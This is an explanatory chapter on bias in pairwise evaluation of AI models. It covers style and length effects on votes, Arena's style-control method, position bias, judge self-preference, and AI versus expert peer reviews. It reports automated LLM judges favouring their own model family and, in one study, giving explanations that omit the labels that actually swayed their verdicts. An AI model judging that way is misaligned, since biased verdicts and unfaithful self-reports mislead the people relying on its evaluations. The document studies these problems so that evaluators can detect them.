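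Even a consistent bias may be too small to change the conclusion. When the physicians preferred either OpenEvidence or GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they chose OpenEvidence about 75% of the time. If the two were equally accurate, recognition could produce that result only if the physicians recognised the source in about half of these pairs and chose OpenEvidence every time they did, with the other half splitting evenly. This is unlikely, because they rated about eight pairs each and never received a list of the systems. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only 0.6 points apart in overall win difference on accuracy, so even a tiny bias could have reversed their order.

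## Preference for style when the source is unknown

Perfect blinding would remove identity bias, but a rater who doesn't know who wrote a response can still reward it for being long, neatly laid out or confident. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. Answers A and B both explain that it can raise blood pressure and advise asking a pharmacist. A is 60 words of plain text, while B is 150 words with a heading and two warnings in bold. A nurse picks B because it looks thorough, which is a style preference. A doctor who trusts ChatGPT also picks B, because the layout looks like ChatGPT's, which is identity bias. A label naming Claude as B's author might change the doctor's vote but not the nurse's. Removing the heading and bold type might change both votes, because the layout influenced both raters.

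### Mistakes that raters forgave

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways to find out which flaws raters overlook. Some answers were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. GPT-4 wrote every answer, with some editing by hand, so raters' preferences among AI companies couldn't affect the result.

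The raters were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts (people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country), GPT-4 and Claude 1. Wu and Aji gave each type of answer an Elo rating. The table shows seven of the twelve types.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
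| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

By these ratings, crowd workers would prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of the errors were obvious, such as a sample answer that recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Experts would prefer the correct answer 69% of the time. They mostly didn't penalize bad grammar, whereas GPT-4 penalized it more than major factual errors. The experts judged only 200 pairs, though, so small differences in their column mean little.

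Length wasn't purely a matter of style here, since a 100-word answer can hold more advice than a 50-word one. The prompt also told the two AI judges to consider the level of detail. Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones overall, but on accuracy alone it rated the short correct ones higher (1158 to 993). Crowd workers still rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors as almost equally accurate (963 and 955). Separate questions therefore help only when the raters check the facts.

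### What blind voters reward

*JudgmentBench* provides stronger evidence that length itself sways people, because the lawyers' preference shifted when the researchers replaced the weaker documents with longer ones. Most other recent evidence on human raters comes from websites where people vote before they see the models' names.

One such site is Showdown, run by the data company Scale AI, where users occasionally choose between two unnamed answers in the middle of a chat. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to favour answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought. Organisers can't remove this effect by cleaning up the text alone.

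Tone is also associated with votes. In April 2025, Arena had a language model label the tone of the answers on its site. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

None of these figures proves that style caused the votes. A longer answer may contain more information, and a model that writes cheerfully may also be a better model. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) partly addressed this problem by adjusting for which model wrote each answer in 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival (a typical difference between two answers) had 11.0% higher odds of winning. The figure was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety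 of vocabulary. Between two equally strong models, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%.

The association with bold type was 15.8% when people voted after one question but only 3.1% when they had asked several. Voters may rely less on layout once they have seen more of each model. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the site, acknowledges that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

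### How Arena adjusts for style

Since 2024, Arena has offered a ranking that tries to separate style from the rest of a model's appeal. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes how. The method, called style control, adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz)))

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly length is associated with winning. Headings, lists and bold type each have their own term of the same form. The analyst estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together from the votes.

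To calculate z, the analyst first divides the difference in length by the total length. For answers of 500 and 300 tokens, this gives

(500 − 300) / (500 + 300) = 200 / 800 = 0.25

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' total length makes a gap of 20 tokens count for little between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (0.02) and for a lot between answers of 40 and 20 (0.33). The analyst then standardises the result, so that z = 1 means a gap of one standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.25, a pair with a result of 0.25 would have z = 1.

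LMSYS found a length coefficient of 0.249, which means that when z = 1 and the models are equally strong, the longer answer should win about 56% of the time. This is equivalent to a 43-point Elo advantage. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold type (0.019) were much smaller. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because lists tend to appear in longer answers and their coefficient then included part of the effect of length.

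A small invented example shows how the method separates length from strength. Models A and B meet 100 times. A's answer is longer by one standard deviation in 80 of the pairs, and A wins 48 of those, or 60%. In the other 20 pairs it is shorter by the same amount, and A wins 10, or 50%. A has 58 wins in total, which puts it 56 Elo points ahead in the ordinary model. With the length term, the two sets of votes give two equations:

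a − b + γ = ln(60/40) = 0.405

a − b − γ = ln(50/50) = 0

Both a − b and γ are therefore about 0.203. A's lead shrinks to 35 Elo points, and the model predicts that A would win 55% of the time if the answers were equally long.

The table shows how the adjustment changed the 2024 ranks of some well-known models. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
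|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell behind larger ones they had matched or beaten in the raw votes. Many people find the new ranking more plausible, but that doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

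Style control is now the default view on Arena's main text leaderboard, as the tracking site LLM Reference recorded in October 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other changes to the method. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind comparisons partway through. These votes favored answers on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

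### What the adjustment assumes

Style control removes any association between length and winning that remains after accounting for the models' overall strengths. That is right if voters are rewarding padding. But suppose a model's longer answers win because they, unlike its shorter ones, list the exceptions to a rule. The length coefficient will absorb part of the value of the exceptions, and the model will lose credit for including them. More votes won't help, because they will reflect the same mixture of padding and content.

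LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a question that needs reasoning, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length and formatting directly.

Style control can also correct for too little, because it adjusts only for the features on its list. The 2024 version didn't measure tone, so it didn't correct for any votes a model won by sounding cheerful. When Arena added tone and emoji in April 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Zilinskas and colleagues' result on vocabulary suggests that the list is still incomplete, although varied vocabulary may also reflect more specific content.

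The method also gives each feature a single coefficient, which assumes that the feature has the same effect in every context. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when answers were short and 6.3% higher odds when they were long. Arena's use of relative length should reduce this problem, but it doesn't account for differences between topics. Bold type was associated with 64% higher odds of winning in questions about politics and 15% higher odds in questions about education.

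### Other ways to hold style constant

Instead of fitting a regression, an analyst can stratify, comparing win rates within groups of pairs that have a similar difference in length. The length check in Feng and colleagues' survey was a simple version. Stratifying doesn't require a formula for how length affects votes, and readers can see how many comparisons support each figure. But it needs a lot of data, especially with several features, since three bands each for length, lists, headings and bold type make 81 groups. It also fails when two models almost never write answers of similar length, as with the two versions in the psychiatric interviews. A regression still produces an estimate in such cases, but only by extrapolating.

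Stratifying by length doesn't control for content either. If one model usually writes 600 words and another 200, pairs of equal length contain unusually short answers from the first and unusually long answers from the second, and those answers may come from unusual questions.

An organiser can also set a penalty for length in advance. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) judges answers of up to 300 English words as they stand, but requires an answer well beyond that range to be a full grade better just to tie. This makes the organiser's preference explicit, and the size of the penalty doesn't have to be estimated. The drawback is that the penalty is the same whether the extra words are padding or useful detail.

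A third approach is to ask every model for the same format, such as at most 300 words in plain paragraphs. This suits work that already has a fixed format, such as a one-page briefing. For other work, it changes what the comparison measures, because a model that normally explains things well in a table can't use one. A model that ignores the word limit may also gain an advantage unless the organiser enforces the limit. Even when every response follows the format, tone and vocabulary will still differ.

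The cleanest test of layout is the experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, in which a site shows some voters an answer with formatting and others the same answer without it. Any difference in votes must then come from the formatting. Length is harder to test this way because doubling the length of an answer means adding either content or padding.

### When a right answer exists

If style badly distorted pairwise comparisons, those comparisons should rank models poorly on questions with known answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this on five benchmarks, including school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. They then gave an automated judge, gpt-oss-20b, pairs of answers without the solution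 and asked it to choose the one more likely to be correct.

Remeli and Hardt report rank correlations above 0.9 between the resulting Bradley-Terry rankings and the models' true accuracy. The two rankings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently on four of the benchmarks, and 20% on SimpleQA, where the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions. When the judge instead marked each SimpleQA answer as right or wrong, the disagreement rose to 38%.

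Adjusting for length, headings, lists and bold type made little difference to these results. This is surprising, because in about 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. Even a ranking based only on those pairs agreed fairly well with accuracy.

Part of the explanation is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model finishes its answer and then repeats itself. Weaker models did this more often, so a judge that favoured less repetitive answers tended to choose the more accurate model. To test whether echo affected the judge, they added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs and had OpenAI's o3 judge them. When both answers were right or both wrong, adding repeated text to answer A cut the chance that o3 chose A from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, the effect was small and not clearly different from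 zero.

Remeli and Hardt say that whether their result holds for open-ended tasks remains an open question, but the echo experiment suggests a partial answer. Surface features mattered little when one answer was plainly wrong and a lot when both were equally correct. Style should therefore rarely help a medical answer win if raters notice an error in it. But many pairs of legal memos or clinical answers are about equally correct, as the frequent ties in Feng and colleagues' survey suggest. In such pairs, style improves the ranking only if it happens to correlate with quality, as the absence of echo did.

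There are other reasons for caution. All the judges were AI models instructed to judge correctness rather than preference. Wu and Aji's crowd workers, who could choose more freely, often overlooked obvious errors. The models tested ranged from very small ones to Claude Opus 4, and a modest style preference is unlikely to reverse such large differences. None of the models had been trained to win these comparisons.

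Human votes provide some support for the optimistic view. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. For 38 models scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the correlation between the index and the raw ranking was 0.72. It fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The drops could be due to chance, and exam-like benchmarks don't measure everything users want. Still, there is no sign that style control brings the ranking closer to ability on such tests.

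### Bias or part of quality

People who consider style a bias argue that a comparison should measure how much an answer helps its user, and that bold type adds no facts. They are right about Wu and Aji's crowd workers, because someone who follows the longer answer and drinks ten cups of coffee a day is worse off than someone who follows the short, correct one, even if the longer answer looked helpful.

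Others argue that presentation is part of the work. An accurate answer is of little use to a nurse who can't find the maximum dose in a block of text. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had read. When people have to use the answer, as with the nurse's dose or GDPval's slides, adjusting for layout would discard real differences in quality.

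A style feature such as bold type can be useful, as when it marks the one drug a patient must not take, or decorative, as when it marks every third phrase. A regression that counts bold phrases doesn't separate these uses. Raters can separate them if the organiser asks separately whether the answer is correct and whether its layout makes it easier to use.

When the organiser has only overall votes, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th without style control and first with it, while Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th. A reader who saw only one of those rankings could not tell how much it depended on that setting.

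## Automated judges as blinded raters

Automated judges are popular because they are cheap. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a cost of about a tenth of a cent per verdict with one good set-up and 1.5 cents with another, whereas an expert took over an hour per GDPval comparison. An organiser can also run each comparison with no memory of the previous ones, which is impossible with people. But removing the models' names doesn't blind a judge that can recognise their writing.

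### Running a judge blind

The organiser gives the judge a question and two responses labelled "Answer A" and "Answer B", and keeps the record of which model wrote which elsewhere. Each comparison takes place in a new conversation, so if Grok names itself in one answer, the judge can't use that clue in the next comparison. Khan (2026) used a version of this procedure in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, where five models each ranked five answers to the same prompt. Khan presented the answers in plain text under labels such as "Answer 1" and shuffled them separately for each judge.

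Most careful organisers also run every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees response X as Answer A and response Y as Answer B, and picks A. The organiser then swaps the responses, and the judge picks A again, but A is now Y. The judge chose whichever response came first, so its two verdicts contradict each other. Under the usual rule, a response wins only if the judge picks it in both orders.

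The organiser still has to decide how to score pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. Suppose X wins in both orders in 50 of 100 pairs, Y wins in both orders in 20, and the verdict changes in 30. X's win rate is 65% if each of those 30 counts as half a win, 50% if it counts as no win for either side, and 71% if the organiser drops them. Dropping them tends to exaggerate the gap between X and Y, because the verdict is most likely to change when the responses are close in quality. A more expensive option is to send the 30 pairs to a human.

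Showing each pair once in a random order would also give X about 65% on average, since X would win roughly half of the 30 doubtful pairs. This is fair to both models, but the organiser wouldn't find out that 30 verdicts depended on the order. Contradictions can come from randomness in the judge's output as well as from position bias. Repeating some pairs in the same order shows how often the verdict changes at random.

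Recent figures for position bias are low. Soumik showed five judges pairs of identical answers and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first. The difference was never more than 4 percentage points. Two different answers of similar quality would be a harder test, because a judge that notices two answers are identical can call a tie. The judges, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also no longer current. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine judges always answered "A" in pairwise tasks. Judging each pair in both orders only doubles a small cost, so it is still worth doing.

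### What blinding means for a model that recognises text

Some frontier models, as described earlier, can nearly always name the lab behind a text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. If one of them is the judge, deleting "Claude" from the prompt does little to hide the source. Such a judge is "blind" only in the sense that the prompt contains no information about the source apart from the response itself.

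A judge that can recognise which model wrote a response may not use that ability when it compares quality. An organiser can at least measure the ability by giving the judge the same responses in separate conversations, asking who wrote them, and publishing its accuracy beside the results. The organiser could also choose a judge that is bad at recognition, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but a model that misses differences in style may also miss differences in quality.

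### Three causes of self-preference

A judge might favour its own answers because the prompt names it as the author, because it recognises its own writing, or because it prefers the kind of answer it tends to write. Its answers might also be better, so measuring self-preference requires other raters' ratings of the same answers.

The effect of a label is the easiest to isolate because researchers can swap labels, as Chae and colleagues did with their lists of story ingredients. In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Kothari and Gupta (2025) had GPT-4o choose between two answers blind, then told it which one GPT-4 had written and asked it to choose again. This design is weaker because a judge may change its choice just from being asked twice, and the experiment had no false label for comparison.

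Labels can't explain self-preference in a comparison that hides them. Ansari and colleagues' judges, for example, favoured their own answers even with the names hidden. The remaining explanations are that a judge recognises its own answers, or that it prefers the kind of answer it tends to write.

A judge may favour answers because it believes its own model wrote them or because it likes how they are written. These explanations are hard to separate because both depend on the text. Rewriting an answer in another style makes it harder to recognise, but also removes features the judge may like. Testing the judge on answers it could mistake for its own doesn't help much either. If a Claude judge favours answers by Kimi K3, which other Claude models often mistake for Claude's, it may believe that Claude wrote them or it may like writing that resembles Claude's.

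A better test changes who the judge believes wrote the text and keeps the text the same. Suppose Claude prefers its own answer when there are no labels, and the experimenter then labels that answer as Gemini's. Provided Claude believes the label, the preference should shrink if it came from recognising the answer and persist if it came from the writing style. In the experiment with blog posts described earlier, Claude chose its own posts much less often when they carried Gemini's name, which suggests that its belief about the author mattered. But a false label can also add a bias for or against Gemini, so the drop doesn't measure how much recognition contributed when there were no labels. Labelling the same posts with several rivals' names, and adding a condition that names an unknown model, would help separate these effects.

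The remedy depends on the cause. Light editing might be enough to prevent recognition, but a judge that prefers its own kind of answer needs to be replaced, or at least shouldn't vote on its own work. Khan's five models voted on their own answers. Each judge's top-ranked answer got 5 points and its last got 1, so a model that always put itself first when it deserved a 3 would raise its average over the five judges by 0.4 points. Claude led Grok by only 0.11 (3.49 to 3.38). There is no sign that either model favored itself this way, but excluding each model's vote on itself would have settled the question.

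Self-preference also isn't universal. When Soumik's judges compared answers by Gemini and Claude, they didn't consistently favour their own family.

### The judges and the physicians

Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the pairs of clinical answers that the physicians had rated. They prompted each model to act as an expert US physician and judge the answers on the same five qualities. The models saw only the text of the answers, in random positions and without names. Feng and colleagues don't describe running the pairs in both orders.

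The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, but they disagreed about the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, although the physicians had ranked it last on all five qualities. Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure agreement. Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

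| Judge | Average correlation with physicians | Pairs of systems in the opposite order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 11 |
| All three as a jury | −0.07 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 18 |

Four systems make only six pairs, or 30 across the five qualities. The last column follows from the averages if each quality counts equally and no ranks are tied. The correlations are coarse because reversing one pair on one quality moves the average by 0.07. Gemini's advantage over Claude as a judge amounts to three pairs. The order within some pairs is also nearly arbitrary, since the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy.

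If GPT-5.5 had only moved itself from last place to first on every quality, keeping the other systems in the physicians' order, it would have reversed 15 pairs. It reversed 18, so it must also have disagreed with the physicians about the order of the other systems. A judge that put OpenEvidence first on all five qualities could have reversed at most 15 pairs. GPT-5.5 and the jury each reversed more than that, so each must have put some other system first on at least one quality.

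The names were hidden, so labels didn't cause GPT-5.5's self-preference. A plausible explanation is that it favoured the style of its own answers. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer and may also favour short answers as a judge, whereas the physicians tended to favour longer ones. In Desai and colleagues' test, its successor GPT-6.1 Sol was much worse than Claude and Gemini at naming the lab behind a response. This slightly supports style over GPT-5.5 recognising its own answers as the explanation, though the two versions may differ.

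Feng and colleagues also call the judges overconfident, because their win differences were more extreme than the physicians'. The prompt may have contributed, since it instructed the judges to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers", and the description of the physicians' survey includes no such instruction. On accuracy, for example, the physicians gave OpenEvidence a win difference of 30 points over GPT-5.5, with many ties. If a judge had the same preferences but split every tie in proportion to the wins, its win difference would be 51 points. The judges also ran with reasoning set to "minimal", and might have done better with a higher setting.

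The jury did worse than two of its three members. Pooling judges cancels their errors only if the errors point in different directions. The direction of errors is also the main problem with evaluating an automated grader by its rate of agreement, because that rate doesn't show whether the grader's errors tend to point the same way.

### Why similar agreement doesn't mean similar errors

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare GDPval files as the human experts did. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If there are only two possible verdicts, random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the grader exceeded chance by 16 points and the experts by 21, a larger relative difference than the raw percentages suggest. OpenAI describes the grader as experimental. Because of its limitations, it doesn't cover all 220 public tasks,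 and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

A grader's rate of agreement with experts also doesn't show whether its disagreements favor one model. Suppose experts judge 100 pairs of files from two equally good models and prefer each model's file in 50 pairs. A grader that agrees with them on 66 pairs disagrees on 34. If 17 of those disagreements favor each model, the grader's result is also 50 to 50. If all 34 favor model A, the result is 84 to 16, even though the agreement rate is the same.

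Human graders can also share a bias, but people from different firms have different habits and are likely to make some different mistakes. GDPval's use of three graders per file helps even those out. Running one automated grader three times mostly repeats its mistakes. Since OpenAI trained the grader and also had models in the comparison, the most useful figure would be how often the grader erred for and against each company's files.

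Soumik's results show how one-sided a judge's errors can be. Each judge compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold type. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted answer 76 percentage points more often than the plain one. The gap was 68 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges also differed on length. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 favoured the longer one by 44 points and Claude favoured the shorter one by 12. Switching judges could therefore change a ranking even if both judges agree with people equally often.

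### AI and human peer reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which an AI judge's verdicts were almost unanimous. The experiment used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

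GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews in both orders. It chose the AI review both times in 132 of 134 pairs, and its choice changed with the order in the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors each compared the same ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 95%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the editors judged the same pairs.

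The prompt didn't identify the AI-written review, but GPT-5.5 may well have recognized it. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company so that it wouldn't be judging its own writing. An AI judge may still favor AI writing in general, so they also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead after this change and also led among reviews of similar length. Surface style is therefore unlikely to explain such a lopsided result. The rewritten reviews still made the experts' points, so a judge could tell them from the AI reviews by how many problems they raised or how evenly they covered the paper, though these qualities also make a review useful.

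Turner adds that the editors didn't know that an AI had written one review in each pair. This is stronger blinding than hiding which review was the AI's, since the editors had no reason to look for clues. Some may have suspected it anyway, but for both editors and AI judges, recognising the AI review would more likely have reduced its lead than created it. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, both people and AI judges chose AI passages less often when they knew the source. The more serious concern is that raters may prefer AI writing even when they don't recognise it.

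A bigger weakness is that the editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a criticism sounded useful but not whether it was true. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also relays the objection that they may not have been experts in the papers' fields. GPT-5.5 also made its overall choice from the reviews alone. When King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the manuscripts included, GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

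King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They counted 57 wrong assessments out of 1,039 (5.5%) in the AI reviews written without tools and 152 out of 956 (15.9%) in the human reviews. These counts are better evidence than more preference ratings because a review's polish doesn't affect whether its claims about the manuscript are true.

Erz also objects that an AI model produced the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. King and Worthington say the model decided which dimensions were relevant to each paper before the comparison, from the paper alone, so it couldn't tailor them to the AI review. It could still have favoured dimensions that AI reviewers handle well. But the overall choice between the reviews didn't depend on these dimensions, and it was just as one-sided.

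### Cues that the judge's explanation leaves out

Many judges explain their verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can detect bias from these explanations. Six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the prompt included an invented fact about each text, such as that a human or a language model had written it. The researchers then swapped the two facts and asked again.

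For the stories, the table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first one when it had the favoured label than when the second one had it.

| Judge | Human, not AI | Written in 2025, not 1950 | Educated author, not uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
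| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

The judges almost never mentioned these labels. For the stories, no judge referred to human or AI authorship in more than 1.5% of its explanations, or to the date in more than 5%. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date, though its choices moved by 71 points with it. The prompt asked for only a brief reason, which could explain why a judge would leave out a minor influence, but not one this large.

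Mentioning a label didn't mean that it mattered, either. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, yet changing the ethnicity hardly affected its choices. It mentioned the date in 57%, and changing the date shifted its choices by 32 points. Labels for the author's gender had no consistent effect on any judge. An explanation is therefore poor evidence for or against bias, so an organiser has to swap the label and see whether the verdict changes.

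These are older models, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. But the results are a reason to remove dates, job titles and author descriptions from the prompt along with the models' names. In a comparison like GDPval, a line in a file that calls its author a "senior analyst" might influence a judge in the same way.

### What tested remedies achieved

Soumik tested several remedies on 400 pairs with human preferences. In the most successful one, the judge scored five criteria and reasoned step by step, then repeated the comparison with the order swapped, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. Gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. Swapping the order alone raised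 Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4.7 points, although it had almost no position bias to correct.

Part of the gain may come from ties. People called some of the 400 pairs ties, and a judge got credit on those pairs only if it also called a tie. A rule that turns contradictory verdicts into ties gives the judge more ties, which can raise agreement even if its other verdicts are no better.

Swapping the order also can't correct a preference for a feature of the response itself. A judge that favors bold type or its own writing will pick the same answer in both orders, and the both-orders rule will record a clear win. The 132 consistent verdicts in King and Worthington's experiment rule out position as the reason for the result, but a judge with a strong preference for AI reviews would have been just as consistent.

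## Combining several experts and an automated judge into one score

Suppose three experts rate a response 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and an automated judge rates it 9. The equal-weight mean is (6 + 7 + 8 + 9) / 4 = 7.5. If the judge gets half the weight and the experts share the rest equally, the score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 9 = 8. The median, the midpoint of the two middle ratings, is 7.5.

The choice between 7.5 and 8 depends on how much to trust the judge relative to the experts. Equal weights treat the judge as a fourth expert, while giving it half the weight treats it as worth all three experts together. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because an organiser could cheaply add nine more automated judges, leaving the experts with only 3 of 13 votes.

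The median limits the effect of an extreme rating but gives little protection against a modest bias. Suppose three experts rate a response 6, 7 and 8. If the judge gives it a 10 instead of a 9, the mean rises from 7.5 to 7.75 and the median stays at 7.5. If the judge's unbiased rating would be 7, but it gives an 8 because it is biased towards the family of models that produced the response, the mean rises by 0.25 and the median rises by 0.5, from 7 to 7.5.

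### How the weights change results

Morabito and colleagues had three people rescore a sample of the work participants had made with GPT and Claude models. The raters didn't know which model a participant had used or what score the judge, GPT-5, had given. They gave the GPT-assisted work an average of 3.52 and the Claude-assisted work 3.40, a lead of 0.12. GPT-5 gave 3.85 and 3.56, a lead of 0.29. If GPT-5 counts as one rater in four, the combined lead is 0.16, and if it gets half the weight, the lead is about 0.21. The order stays the same, but the size of GPT's lead depends heavily on how much weight goes to a judge that is itself a GPT model.

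The weight given to each judge can also change how the models rank. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports scores out of 480 for four models from two automated judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. Both judges were also among the four models scored. The table combines the two judges' scores under different weights.

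| Weight on Claude's scores | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 409 | 446 | 273 | 301 |
| 50% | 432 | 444 | 352 | 286 |
| 75% | 444 | 442 | 392 | 278 |
| 100% | 455 | 441 | 431 | 270 |

Claude leads until the scores it gave as a judge get about 73% of the weight; above that, GPT-4o leads. Gemini passes Llama when that weight reaches about 15%. Each judge ranked the other first, so self-preference doesn't explain their top choices. Without the judges' scores for themselves, GPT-4o leads Claude 455 to 446, but those two scores come from different judges, and one may be more generous. The data don't allow a simple correction, because Claude scored Gemini 158 points higher than GPT-4o did and Llama 31 points lower.

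*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* used GPT-4o as a fifth evaluator alongside four medical professionals, although GPT-4o was also one of the three models being compared. Its ratings differed markedly from the professionals'. In an equal-weight mean, its ratings would make up a fifth of the score, enough to decide a close result.

An organiser should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the ranking under several alternative sets of weights. *CogArena* (2026) reports such alternatives for the components of its score, which normally have weights of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. The same model ranks first under every set, but one set moves another model from third place to second.

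### Harsh and lenient raters

When strict and lenient raters score different models, the analyst can correct for the difference by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. Dividing the result by the rater's standard deviation also corrects for some raters using more of the scale than others. For example, a 7 from an expert who averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1 and a 9 from an automated judge that averages 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5 are both two standard deviations above average.

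Rescaling works best when software assigns responses to raters at random. Otherwise, an expert who received the best responses looks lenient, and the correction penalises those responses. Dividing a rater's scores by their spread can also magnify small and possibly meaningless differences when the rater gives nearly everything the same score.

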